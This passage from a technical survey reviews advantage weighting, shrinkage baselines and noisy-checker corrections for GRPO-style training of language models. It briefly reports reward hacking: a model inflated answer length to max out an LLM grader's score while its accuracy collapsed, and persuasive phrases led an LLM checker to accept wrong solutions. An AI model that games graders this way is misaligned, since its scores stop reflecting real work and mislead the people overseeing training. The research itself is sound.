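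The formula is correct. Whether it describes a fault in training depends on what the unanimous groups do to the average, and they do matter, because the zeros they contribute are part of it. Write $s_i$ for the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely, as before, and average the undivided update over all groups:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G (r_i-\mu)\,s_i\Big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

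As shown earlier, subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, so the expected update points exactly towards a higher success rate, whatever the prompt's difficulty. Because this factor is the same for every prompt, it cannot favour easy prompts over hard ones. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the group baseline is unbiased when averaged over all groups.

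The table shows right and wrong answers separately. It uses $p=0.1$, eight answers and no division by the standard deviation. The "ideal" advantage is the reward minus the true success rate.

| | Ideal advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 |

The correct answer gets 0.788 in both averages, which is the ideal value multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, here seven eighths. Leaving out the unanimous groups doesn't change this figure, because a group with a correct answer to a hard prompt is almost never all correct. But it nearly doubles the average penalty on wrong answers. The larger penalty in mixed groups makes up for the all-wrong groups, where wrong answers get no penalty.

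The expected push from a mixed group on this prompt is about 1.5 times the ideal, but the prompt produces such a group only 57% of the time. DAPO's filter preserves this balance if the replacements are fresh random prompts, because hard prompts still enter the batch less often in the same proportion. Resampling the same prompt until it gave a mixed group would break the balance in favour of hard prompts.

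The conditional result does justify some caution about methods that set weights from the success rate in a mixed group, because that rate is a poor guide to the prompt's difficulty. The direction of the error is harder to predict than it seems from the theorem, which applies to a fixed prompt. Someone training a model sees one result and has to guess which kind of prompt produced it. Yang and colleagues picked 50 prompts from each of two mathematics datasets, all with exactly one correct answer in eight, and sampled 128 answers to each. If one in eight usually overstated the success rate, most of these prompts should have had fewer than 16 correct answers in 128. Only 24 of the 50 did in one dataset, and 15 in the other. For prompts with exactly one wrong answer in eight, 12 and 21 of 50 had fewer than 16 wrong answers. The right correction therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset,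 and estimating it takes data from other prompts, which is the idea behind shrinking the baseline.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts extra emphasis on hard prompts, but less in small groups than in very large ones. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer to a prompt with $p=0.1$ would have an advantage of 3. In groups of eight, its advantage averages 2.09 and cannot exceed 2.65. This difference is a drawback only for someone who wants the extra emphasis.

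### HA-DW, a correction based on training history

Yang and colleagues' remedy is history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It compares each prompt's result with a running estimate of how well the model currently does and scales the advantages of right and wrong answers differently.

1. After each batch, compute the fraction of correct answers, $b$.
2. Update the running estimate $C$ to $(1-w)C+wb$. The weight $w$ is the standard deviation of $C$ over recent batches, so the estimate adapts faster when the model is changing quickly.
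3. For each prompt, take the distance $M=|\mu-C|$ between the group's mean reward and the estimate from before the current batch.
4. On prompts harder than the estimate ($\mu<C$), multiply the advantages of correct answers by $\lambda e^{M}$ and those of wrong answers by $\lambda e^{-M}$. On easier prompts, swap the two factors.

The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. Suppose $C=0.5$, $\lambda=1.3$ and one of eight answers is correct. Then $M=0.375$, and the correct answer's advantage changes from $+2.65$ to $+5.00$, while each incorrect answer's advantage changes from $-0.38$ to $-0.34$. The advantages in the group no longer sum to zero.

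On average, this adjustment acts as a weight on the whole prompt, even though it is made within the group. For right/wrong rewards, the direction $s_i$ averages $\nabla_\theta p/p$ over correct answers and $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. So any rule that makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, by amounts that depend only on how many were correct, has an expected update along $\nabla_\theta p$. The rule determines the step's length and noise. HA-DW lengthens the step for prompts far from the model's current average, so it is best judged as a preference about which prompts to learn from.

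As a preference, HA-DW improved accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests. They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per prompt, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. HA-DW raised GRPO's average from 46.5% to 48.7% with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% with Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 25.7% to 27.1% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Over five repeated runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, each benchmark improved by 1.4 to 3.2 points, with standard deviations of at most 0.6. On the MATH500 benchmark, the gain came from the harder problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW added only 0.5 points to the five-benchmark average. With the same total number of generated tokens, HA-DW led by 1.5 points.

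The ablations support the theory less well. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1%, so the training history accounts for less than a percentage point. The constant $\lambda$ matters more. Setting $\lambda=1$ gave an average of 47.4% and less than half of the full gain. The average peaked at 48.7% with $\lambda=1.3$ and fell to 47.3% with $\lambda=2$. This sensitivity is odd because $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage in the batch, the runs had no drift penalty, and the AdamW optimiser nearly cancels a constant factor. Gradient clipping might explain part of it. The proof that HA-DW reduces the conditional bias also requires $\lambda$ to lie in a range that depends on the prompt, but the experiments used one value for all prompts.

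### Other weights based on the success rate

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) sets how much each prompt counts by directly choosing the multiplier on the contrast between right and wrong answers. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group, the standard multipliers are $\sigma^2 = \hat p(1-\hat p)$ without division by $\sigma$, and $\sigma = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ in GRPO. Both treat hard and easy prompts symmetrically. The paper's asymmetric rules use $1-\hat p$ (Linear-R), $\sqrt{1-\hat p}$ (Sqrt-R), or a constant $\tfrac12$ below $\hat p=\tfrac12$ and GRPO's value above it (Plateau-R).

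*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies GRPO's advantages by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma=0.5$, which reduces the weight on easy prompts. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that favours hard prompts, dividing GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{\hat p}$, with one that favours easy prompts, dividing them by $\sqrt{1-\hat p}$.

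For groups of eight, the rules weight prompts as follows, relative to a group with four correct answers:

| Rule | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct | Uses all-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | no |
| GRPO | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | no |
| F-GRPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.88 | 1 | 0.33 | no |
| Plateau-R | 1.00 | 1 | 0.66 | yes |
| Hard-focused | 1.32 | 1 | 0.50 | no |
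| Sqrt-R | 1.32 | 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| Linear-R | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| Easy-focused | 0.50 | 1 | 1.32 | no |

The difference in the last column matters because Linear-R gives every wrong answer an advantage of $-1$, even in all-wrong groups. A prompt that the model never solves therefore still lowers the probability of the answers it tried. On average this shifts probability towards correct answers, but if correct answers are very rare, the shift is tiny compared with the noise.

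#### Asymmetric weights when the model starts from scratch

Heckel and colleagues found that asymmetric weights helped when the model rarely succeeded at first. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, with 16 answers per prompt. Accuracy started at about 2.5%. It reached about 80% with the three asymmetric rules, and about 74% with GRPO, the undivided update and a rule that weights all mixed groups equally. They repeated Linear-R three times with similar results. The rules ranked in the same order when they trained a Llama-3.1 base model on grade-school word problems, where accuracy started below 2%. In two other set-ups, where fine-tuning on worked examples had already raised accuracy to 30% and 40%, the rules made no notable difference.

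In the puzzle experiment, all rules performed alike for the first 150 to 200 steps, and the gap opened only once accuracy was already near 74%, so the benefit does not seem to come from help early in training. Heckel and colleagues suggest that the gap opened because many prompts still had very low success rates at step 220, and GRPO and the undivided update gave those prompts little weight. Starting from scratch may matter mainly because it leaves many solvable prompts unsolved late in training.

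Yu and colleagues' comparison fits this reading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight answers per prompt. The easy-focused rule produced correct answers to training problems fastest at first, but the hard-focused rule overtook it later. In the final tests, the hard-focused model did best on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, while the easy-focused model was marginally ahead in single-attempt accuracy on AMC23 and MATH.

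#### Less weight on easy prompts

F-GRPO has a different motive. Its target is the loss of variety that often follows this kind of training, when a model becomes better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many. Plyusov and colleagues trace part of the loss to mixed groups that contain no example of a rare correct solution. If all correct solutions together have probability $p$ and the rare ones have probability $\tau$, the chance of such a group is

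$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For $p=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$, the probability that a group updates the model without including the rare solution is 45% with two answers per group, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. In very small groups, all the answers often get the same reward, so the model doesn't change. Very large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight often update the model without including it, and these updates tend to reinforce the common solutions at its expense.

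With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, F-GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 38.6%, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Ordinary GRPO needed groups of 32 to reach a similar 70.1%, but with higher single-attempt accuracy, at 39.2%. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, the 256-attempt success rate always rose, by 3.9 points on average, and single-attempt accuracy never fell.

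The focal weight shrinks the average update, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with a correspondingly lower learning rate as a control. That alone raised the 256-attempt score to 69.2%, which matches 5.1 points of F-GRPO's 6.2-point gain. The base model scored 70.5% before either method was applied, so both may largely be preserving what the model could already do. The evidence for the weighting is stronger on tasks outside mathematics, where the 256-attempt score was 55.9% for GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% with F-GRPO.

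#### Weights that change during training

Since easy prompts seemed to help early and hard ones late, Yu and colleagues combined the two rules in a method called A-GRAE. It uses the batch's mean reward $\omega$ as a measure of progress and multiplies each GRPO advantage by

$$\frac{\omega}{2\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac{1-\omega}{2\sqrt{1-\hat p}}.$$

As $\omega$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor for a group with one success in eight rises from 0.71 to 1.24, and the factor for seven in eight falls by the same amount. A second part of the method reduces the advantages of correct answers while the batch's mean reward is low. It comes from an experiment in which dividing all positive advantages by ten preserved more variety than GRPO did, but made training unstable later, when the number of problems the model never solved suddenly rose.

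A-GRAE raised GRPO's single-attempt accuracy from 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH, from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025 and from 60.2% to 62.6% on AMC23. The 256-attempt score on AIME rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, a gain of only three of the 30 problems.

On hard prompts early in training, HA-DW amplifies correct answers while A-GRAE can damp them, yet each reports gains of one to three points over GRPO. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and training settings differ, but they make it hard to attribute either gain to the theory behind the method. A fair test would compare both methods with a plain prompt weight that puts the same average emphasis on hard prompts, retuning the learning rate for each.

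*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* also considers the model's confidence in its own answers. Its method, CoDaPO, combines confidence and the observed success rate into a bounded value for each question. It uses this value to scale the updates and to give extra attempts to questions that are hard but within reach. The extra attempts are sensible because more samples make a mixed group more likely, whereas a weight has no effect on a group whose advantages are all zero. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods on twelve benchmarks with the same computing budget. Heckel and colleagues note that CoDaPO applies its difficulty weight together with the confidence term, so its gains don't show the effect of difficulty alone.

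### Informative groups and reliable groups

All these rules use the success rate to estimate how much the model could still learn from a prompt, but the success rate doesn't show whether the rewards are correct. If one of eight answers to a hard problem is correct, the group is informative, meaning that learning from it would improve the model a lot. If the one success is instead a wrong answer that the checker accepted, the group has the same success rate and gets the same weight, but training on it reinforces a mistake.

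Yang and colleagues tested HA-DW under these conditions by flipping the rewards on a random subset of hard prompts during training. GRPO's average fell from 46.5% to 43.5%, and HA-DW's fell from 48.7% to 44.1%, so HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. With more errors, or with errors that favour one kind of wrong answer, giving hard prompts extra weight could well do more harm than good.

Even a perfect checker leaves some unreliability, because one correct answer is a small sample. Its length, wording and detours get the same push as the idea that solved the problem. If right and wrong answers vary equally in such incidental features, the noise variance of the contrast between $k$ correct and $G-k$ wrong answers is proportional to

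$$\frac1k+\frac1{G-k}=\frac{1}{G\sigma^2}.$$

The noise variance of the contrast between successes and failures is 2.3 times as large with one success in eight answers as with four. A statistician combining equally important contrasts would weight each in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which here means in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The update without division by $\sigma$ uses exactly this weighting, so there is a reason to give hard prompts low weight. Heckel and colleagues also note that gradients on hard prompts are unreliable. Linear-R takes noisier steps to make more progress on unsolved problems, which worked well in the from-scratch runs, where the checker could verify the arithmetic exactly.

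To get a signal from groups in which every answer was correct, Tan and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. When they used these grades as the only reward, the model learned to write ever longer answers, which the grader scored highly. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%, then declined to 29.6% before collapsing to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum.

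PAPO computes the usual GRPO advantage from the checker's right/wrong rewards and adds a second advantage that compares the grades of correct answers only. A wrong answer can no longer gain from a good grade, and groups with only correct answers contribute to training again whenever their grades differ. Accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%, five points above GRPO's peak. However, PAPO still divides the second advantage by the standard deviation of the correct answers' grades, so when those answers are about equally good, a single half-point grading error produces a full-size update.

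## Steadying a small group's average with data from other prompts

GRPO uses the average reward of a prompt's group of answers as its baseline. With only four answers, this average is a rough estimate of how often the model solves the prompt, even if the checker scores every answer correctly. If the true success rate is 50%, the average of four right/wrong rewards has a standard error of 0.25, so averages of 0.25 and 0.75 are both common. Several methods reduce this sampling error by mixing rewards from other prompts or from earlier in training into the baseline.

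### What a noisy baseline costs

A noisy baseline doesn't push training in a wrong direction, provided that it doesn't depend on the answer being scored. It makes each update more erratic. The leave-one-out baseline, which averages the other $G-1$ rewards, shows by how much. A right/wrong reward has variance $p(1-p)$, so the advantage of one answer has variance

$$p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,p(1-p).$$

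The second term on the left is the baseline's error, which makes up $1/G$ of the total. If the gradient directions of right and wrong answers are about equally large, even using the true success rate as the baseline could remove only $1/G$ of the sampling variance in a prompt's gradient.

| Answers per prompt | Standard error of the mean, $p=50\%$ | Standard error of the mean, $p=10\%$ | Gradient variance that a perfect baseline would remove |
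|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 6% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on what any method can gain by improving only the baseline. Gradient variance also falls as the number of prompts per step rises, so a perfect baseline for groups of eight would reduce it about as much as sampling one seventh more prompts.

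### Stein's result and empirical Bayes

The obvious way to estimate many averages is to estimate each from its own data. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that this is not the best one can do. Suppose there are $n\ge 3$ unknown means, with one normally distributed measurement $x_k$ of each and a known error variance $\epsilon^2$. For any fixed target $c$, the James–Stein estimate

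$$c+\left(1-\frac{(n-2)\,\epsilon^2}{\sum_j (x_j-c)^2}\right)(x_k-c)$$

has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. It pulls every measurement towards $c$, and pulls harder when the measurements scatter no more than their noise would explain. This is shrinkage. The guarantee covers the total only. A mean that really does lie far from the others may come out worse.

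In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the classical guarantee doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because its rewards are not normally distributed. They keep the principle but derive their own rule.

Empirical Bayes makes it easier to see why shrinkage works. It treats the success rates of all prompts as draws from one population. If the average prompt has a success rate of 40% and a particular prompt has just produced four wrong answers, its rate is probably low but probably not zero. Empirical Bayes estimates the distribution of success rates from the batch, then uses it to correct each prompt's average. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would require specifying that distribution in advance.

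### How EBPO sets the baseline

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, apply this idea to GRPO. Their method, empirical Bayes policy optimisation (EBPO), replaces the group mean $\mu$ with

$$V=(1-S)\,\mu+S\,\mu_{\text{glob}},\qquad S=\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2/G}{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2/G+\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{glob}}$ is the average reward over all prompts so far, $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is the variance of rewards among answers to one prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2$ is the variance of the success rate across prompts. The numerator of $S$ is the sampling variance of a group mean. The global mean gets more weight in the baseline when the group is smaller or the prompts have more similar success rates.

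Suppose, in round figures, that $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2=0.2$, $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2=0.05$, the global mean is 0.4 and all of a group's answers are wrong. With four answers, the sampling variance is $0.2/4=0.05$, so $S=0.5$ and the baseline is $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.4=0.2$. With 16 answers, the sampling variance falls to 0.0125, $S$ to 0.2 and the baseline to 0.08. In theory, mixing in the global mean reduces the baseline's squared error by the fraction $S$, which is half for groups of four.

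The paper's notation gives $S$ a subscript for the prompt, but its algorithm computes a single value per step. It takes both variances from running totals over all prompts, so it shrinks every group's average by the same proportion. This is sensible because an all-wrong group has a reward variance of zero, so using each group's own variance would give $S=0$ for exactly the groups whose averages most need correcting. Zeng and colleagues also prove, for the leave-one-out version, that the best coefficient is the same for every prompt.

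This means that EBPO cannot single out any group as unreliable. It also does not change the comparison within a group, since all answers to a prompt share one baseline. If a checker passes a wrong answer, that answer's advantage before rescaling is still one point higher than that of the answers that failed.

The running totals differ from the formula in two ways. First, the algorithm takes $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ from all rewards pooled together, which includes the differences between prompts. In the example with four answers, this alone would raise $S$ from 0.50 to 0.56. Second, the algorithm takes $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2$ from the observed group means without subtracting their sampling noise, because the subtraction can give a negative variance. This lowers $S$. Together, the two changes bring $S$ to 0.38 in the example and keep it from ever exceeding about 0.5. *Designing Instance-Level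 Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar baseline for image generation, but subtracts the noise and replaces any negative result with zero.

A further step undoes part of the design. After subtracting the baseline, EBPO subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. With one value of $S$ and equal group sizes, the average advantage is $S$ times the gap between the batch's mean reward $m$ and the stored global mean. Subtracting it leaves

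$$r_i-(1-S)\mu-S\,m.$$

The stored mean cancels, and the baseline shrinks towards the current batch's average. The history affects the baseline only through the two variances in $S$.

### Whether all-wrong groups become informative

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. Under EBPO, every answer in an all-wrong group gets a raw advantage of $-Sm$, which is $-0.2$ in the example with four answers. Han and colleagues call this signal informative and count it among the method's main benefits.

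Splitting the advantage into two parts shows what the signal is worth:

$$r_i-V=(r_i-\mu)+S(\mu-m).$$

The first part is the ordinary advantage without division by the standard deviation, which is zero when every answer in the group is wrong. The second part is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't rank them. It pushes them all up or all down, depending on whether the group did better or worse than the batch average.

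Now average over all the groups that a prompt could produce, treating $m$ as fixed (with hundreds of answers in a batch, one prompt barely moves it). The term $Sm$ doesn't depend on the answers, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient, as with any such baseline. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G (r_i-V)\,s_i\Big]=\frac{G-1+S}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,p,$$

where $s_i$ is again the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely. Without shrinkage the factor is $(G-1)/G$. For groups of four with $S=0.5$ it rises from 0.75 to 0.875, equally for every prompt, and a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

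If the model can never solve a prompt, every answer in every group is wrong and gets $-0.2$. Since $\nabla_\theta p$ is zero, the resulting gradient contributions average to zero, so the prompt adds only noise to the step, whereas GRPO would have left it out. On prompts that the model solves occasionally, the penalties help a little, but their signal-to-noise ratio is as poor as Linear-R's.

EBPO gives every all-wrong group in a batch the same penalty, $-Sm$, which varies only between batches that differ in difficulty. Han and colleagues also suggest that EBPO punishes failure on easy tasks more than on hard ones, but it cannot do this within a batch.

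Two of their measurements therefore need careful interpretation. Gradients were larger under EBPO than under GRPO. They take this as confirmation that the penalties carry information, but random pushes also make gradients larger. The model's outputs also stayed more varied under EBPO. Their proof that this should happen relies on dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and the baseline cancels out, so greater variety isn't evidence for shrinkage even if the proof's assumptions hold.

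### EBPO's results

Han and colleagues sorted the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17K into nine topics and trained three models on them one topic at a time. They used the same order for every method they compared. The scores below are average accuracies for Qwen3-8B over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Answers per prompt | EBPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.39 | 58.72 | 52.63 |
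| 8 | 65.54 | 54.26 | 46.69 |
| 16 | 64.64 | 63.16 | 56.36 |
| 32 | 62.41 | 62.91 | 56.90 |

The gains are large for small groups and absent for large ones, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't seem to explain their size. For groups of eight, the round figures used above give $S=1/3$. Removing a third of the baseline's error would remove about 4% of the gradient variance, which seems too little to produce an 11-point gain.

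Another possible explanation for much of EBPO's lead at eight answers per prompt is an unlucky GRPO run. GRPO's score fell by 4.5 points when the group grew from four answers to eight, then rose by 8.9 points at 16. Larger groups give a less noisy baseline and are less often unanimous, so the theory doesn't predict a dip. If identical training runs can end several points apart by chance, chance could explain both the dip and EBPO's 5.7-point lead at four answers. DAPO also fell by 5.9 points between four and eight answers, so an unreported difference between the experiments might also be responsible.

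Han and colleagues evaluated each model 32 times, which averages out luck in answering the test questions but not luck in training. They report no repeated training runs. EBPO leads in three of the four rows, and its average advantage over all four is 4.5 points. The table is therefore some evidence that EBPO as a whole helps, but not enough to establish by how much.

The results on the other models are less convincing. On Qwen3-14B with four answers per prompt, the paper lists averages of 61.35 for EBPO, 61.34 for DAPO and 59.88 for GRPO. EBPO's five scores actually average 61.75, which makes its lead over DAPO 0.4 points instead of 0.01, but both leads are negligible. EBPO beat GRPO on both years of the AIME competition but lost to it on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, EBPO scored 10.0 and GRPO scored 9.0.

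The order of the data seems to matter as much as the baseline. When Han and colleagues shuffled the problems, EBPO's average fell to 60.0 on the 8B model, 1.3 points above GRPO's score on sorted data, and to 59.9 on the 14B model, level with GRPO's score on sorted data. They attribute the drop to a worse prior, because an average over one topic predicts a prompt's success rate better than an average over all topics. This is plausible, although a running total that weights all past rewards equally would adapt slowly to a new topic, while the current batch's mean, which replaces the stored one, adapts at once.

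EBPO also divides by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's, so the comparison with GRPO tests both changes together. The nearest control is Dr. GRPO, which divides by neither and scored 56.67 on the 8B model. A direct test would be to run EBPO with $S$ fixed at zero and everything else unchanged.

### A leave-one-out version

Zeng and colleagues ran something close to that test. Their comparison method uses the leave-one-out mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and their own method differs from it only in shrinking the baseline. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, in a batch of $n$ prompts, the baseline is

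$$b_{ij}=(1-\lambda_i)\,\hat\mu_i^{-j}+\lambda_i\,\hat\mu_{-i},\qquad \lambda_i=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac{\epsilon_i^2}{\epsilon_i^2+\tau_i^2}.$$

The first mean covers the other answers to the same prompt, and the second covers all the other prompts. The coefficient, also computed only from the other prompts, weighs the average sampling variance of a group mean, $\epsilon_i^2$, against the variance between the group means, $\tau_i^2$. Because $b_{ij}$ does not depend on answer $j$, the expected gradient is correct, even though the baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's success rate. The method has no settings to tune and adds almost no computation.

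They measured the gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. For each of 128 problems they generated 256 answers, computed a precise gradient from all of them, and used it to measure the squared error of the gradient from a small sample. Shrinkage cut this error by 12.5% with two answers per prompt, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. As expected, these figures are below the ceilings in the first table and shrink as group size grows. In a separate check against 128 answers per problem, shrinkage cut the error of the baseline itself by 39%, 25% and 13%. Multiplying those reductions by the ceilings gives predicted gradient improvements of about 20%, 6% and 2%, so the measured benefit for groups of eight is larger than predicted. Each figure is an average over only 20 batches.

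Reductions measured during training were much larger in some runs, at 11%, 17%, 32% and 67%. The 67% reduction exceeds the 50% that a perfect baseline could remove even with two answers per prompt. The two runs had probably produced different models by then, so the comparison involved more than the change of baseline. The figures measured on a fixed model are therefore a better guide.

The reduction in gradient variance also depends on the kind of data. On one fixed model with four answers per prompt, a coefficient of 0.4 reduced the variance by 14.7% on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars and by 11.8% on arithmetic puzzles. On an even mixture of the two, it reduced the variance by only 5.3%, although the model's success rates on the two kinds of puzzle were similar. Zeng and colleagues found that 0.4 was still about the best coefficient for the mixture.

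The accuracy gains are modest and fairly consistent. The best-controlled test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on GSM8K, with five random seeds per setting. Final accuracy was 55.22% with two answers per prompt, 57.33% with four and 58.93% with eight. The best of five other baselines scored 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 points lower, respectively. With larger models and four answers per prompt, mathematics scores rose by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms, or about one to three points on a score of 50%. Logic-puzzle scores rose by 4.8% to 15.2%.

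Zeng and colleagues also tried a reward model, which is harder because its scores have no meaningful zero. If it scores all answers to one prompt two points higher than answers to other prompts, shrinkage leaves part of that difference in the advantage of every answer to that prompt. The effect on the updates averages out but adds noise. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ limits this noise, since widely differing prompt averages make $\tau_i^2$ large and $\lambda_i$ small. In their run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.3% to 56.7%, and on its creative-writing prompts from 20.2% to 23.4%.

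This is the version to try first if you can sample only two or four answers per prompt. It has the cleanest theory of these methods, is the only one tested with repeated training runs, and has almost no downside if it doesn't help. With 16 or more answers per prompt, there is little left to gain.

### Borrowing from history

A trainer can also look back in time. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort prompts into clusters of similar meaning before training and keep a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. For a prompt in cluster $k$, the baseline $b$ and the divisor $d$ are

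$$b=w_k\,\mu_k+(1-w_k)\,\mu,\qquad d=\sqrt{w_k\,\sigma_k^2+(1-w_k)\,\sigma^2},$$

with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ from the cluster's history and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current group. The advantage is $(r_i-b)/d$. The weight is $w_k=e^{-u_k/T}$, where $u_k$ is the standard error of the cluster's historical mean and $T$ is a constant. A cluster with plentiful, consistent history gets a weight near one, and a cluster that has not come up before gets zero.

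This is the only one of these methods whose weight varies with a measure of uncertainty, but the uncertainty is that of the history, not the current group. Also, a large cluster that mixes easy problems with impossible ones could have a small standard error, and so a high weight, even though its average would be wrong for nearly every prompt in it. The coefficients in EBPO and in Zeng and colleagues' method guard against this by comparing sampling noise with the spread between prompts.

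The history is also short. Chang and colleagues used an update rate of 0.9, so nine tenths of a cluster's statistics come from the latest batch in which it appeared. Because each batch held 16 prompts, the history may often be one or two recent prompts on a similar subject.

When every answer in a group is wrong, they all again receive the same penalty. With a historical mean of 0.4, a historical variance of 0.24 and a weight of one half, each answer gets $-0.2/\sqrt{0.12}=-0.58$. Chang and colleagues report that far more prompts had a usable signal than under GRPO. However, they count a prompt as usable if its divisor is not close to zero, and blending in the history almost guarantees that. They don't claim that the resulting gradient is unbiased.

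Their accuracy results are strong on the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight answers per prompt and six mathematics scores averaged:

| Weight on history | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.5% |
| Fixed at one half | 43.7% |
| From the amount of history only | 49.7% |
| From the spread of past rewards only | 49.1% |
| From the standard error (full method) | 51.7% |

A fixed weight did worse than no history, so the choice of weight clearly mattered in these runs. It is less clear that the weight needs to track uncertainty, because the comparison includes only one fixed value, and a different constant might have done as well as the partial versions. On three other models, the full method beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 2.8 points, which is closer to the gain one might expect from a better baseline.

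History from the same prompt would avoid the problem of mismatched clusters. In Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PSPO*, the trainer keeps a running mean for each prompt and updates it at every visit:

$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}}=\bar\mu_{\text{old}}+\alpha(\mu-\bar\mu_{\text{old}}).$$

A similar rule tracks the standard deviation. These running statistics may be out of date, because a whole pass through the data can separate two visits to a prompt, and the model changes in the meantime. When Zhu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, accuracy was highest at 0.99, where 99% of the mean comes from the current group. Weighting all past visits equally did worst. At 0.99 the baseline is almost the same as GRPO's. If the old mean was 0.4 and every answer is now wrong, the baseline is 0.004, compared with 0 in GRPO. The divisor differs more, because their formula uses the running standard deviation from before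 the current visit.

Smoothing alone changed GRPO's average over five benchmarks by between −1.2 and +0.4 points on four models, and by +4.2 points on the fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem test, where the score rose from 47.5% to 62.5%, or six more problems solved. Plain GRPO had lowered this model's average from 45.3% to 41.8%, so with smoothing it finished less than a point above where it had started.

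## Correcting for a checker that marks some answers wrongly

A steadier baseline doesn't help when the checker passes wrong answers (false positives) or fails correct ones (false negatives). S-GRPO and Noise-corrected GRPO adjust the advantages using an assumed or measured rate of these errors. Under GRPO, both methods change only the weight of each group as a whole, and they change it in opposite directions.

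### How right/wrong rewards go wrong

In mathematics, most checkers compare only the final answer, so they pass lucky guesses and solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) cites error rates of 3.5% to 51.8% in the reasoning behind correct final answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Such solutions are false positives if the trainer wants sound reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

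El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, cite work in which persuasive phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" led a language model acting as a checker to accept wrong solutions. They also note that text-matching checkers may reject a fraction equivalent to the reference answer. Some training methods have no reference answers and instead score against labels that the model itself produces. Yu, He and colleagues trace most of the noise in that setting to answers on which the model's samples partly agree (*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*).

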